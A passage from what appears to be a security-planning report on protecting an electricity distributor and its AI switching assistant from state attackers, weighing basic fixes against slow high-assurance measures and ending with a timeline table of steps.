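| Few people on site | Recruiting or impersonating staff | Longer repairs |

The switching assistant could work under some of these restrictions. Crews plan most maintenance days ahead, so an assistant with fixed software that took an hour to answer would still be useful. It would not be useful during a storm, when the control room would need its non-AI fallback. A single distributor could hardly justify its own centre, but several utilities might share one, which would become a more valuable target than any one of them.

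### Should basic failures come first?

Many security staff would object that a utility still using default passwords should not buy data diodes. The attacks on American and Polish controllers through default passwords support this objection. A diode on the distributor's business link also would not protect a controller that has its own cellular modem.

The standards support the objection too. SP 800-172 is written for organisations that already meet NIST's basic requirements. NIST (2026) starts from a similar assumption in its outline of controls for predictive AI, such as the distributor's forecaster, though it asked readers whether there was a better starting point. Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures below it, and RAND generally recommends maturing one level before spending on the next. RAND also found that its lower levels closely match industry best practice, which most leading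 AI developers may already follow. Of the 38 attack routes RAND counted, 30 are not limited to OC4 or OC5 attackers.

An operator can fix all its basic security failures and still be unprepared for an attack by a state. Basic measures such as stronger passwords don't prepare staff to run a substation by hand, and in one survey only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Nor will basic security reveal an intruder who already has valid passwords, or a flaw that a trusted vendor has unknowingly shipped. RAND warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another.

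Finishing the basics first also creates a timing problem. A substation controller may stay in place for 15 years, so if the distributor buys controllers this year that can't check signed software or work without a network connection, it will still be using them long after it has fixed its passwords. For this reason, RAND makes an exception to its own advice and tells organisations that need a high security level within a few years to start the slow measures alongside the basics.

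The distributor can therefore order the work by how soon each decision becomes hard to reverse.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Now, whoever the attacker is | Replace default passwords; find and close exposed connections; make offline backups; restrict who can edit the assistant's documents |
| Within a year | Begin hunting for intruders; introduce two-person approval; practise manual operation for longer than two days |
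| At the next contract renewal | Require signed updates, a list of the vendor's own suppliers, and the right to switch AI features off |
| When replacing equipment | Buy controllers that check signed software and can be worked by hand; install one-way links and the cap on switching |
| On warning of a crisis | Stop using the assistant; cut outside connections; send staff to the substations |

Crisis measures cost little until the company uses them, but they depend on earlier purchases and practice. Staff who have never cut the control room's outside connections may discover during a crisis that its radios, clocks or door locks don't work without them.
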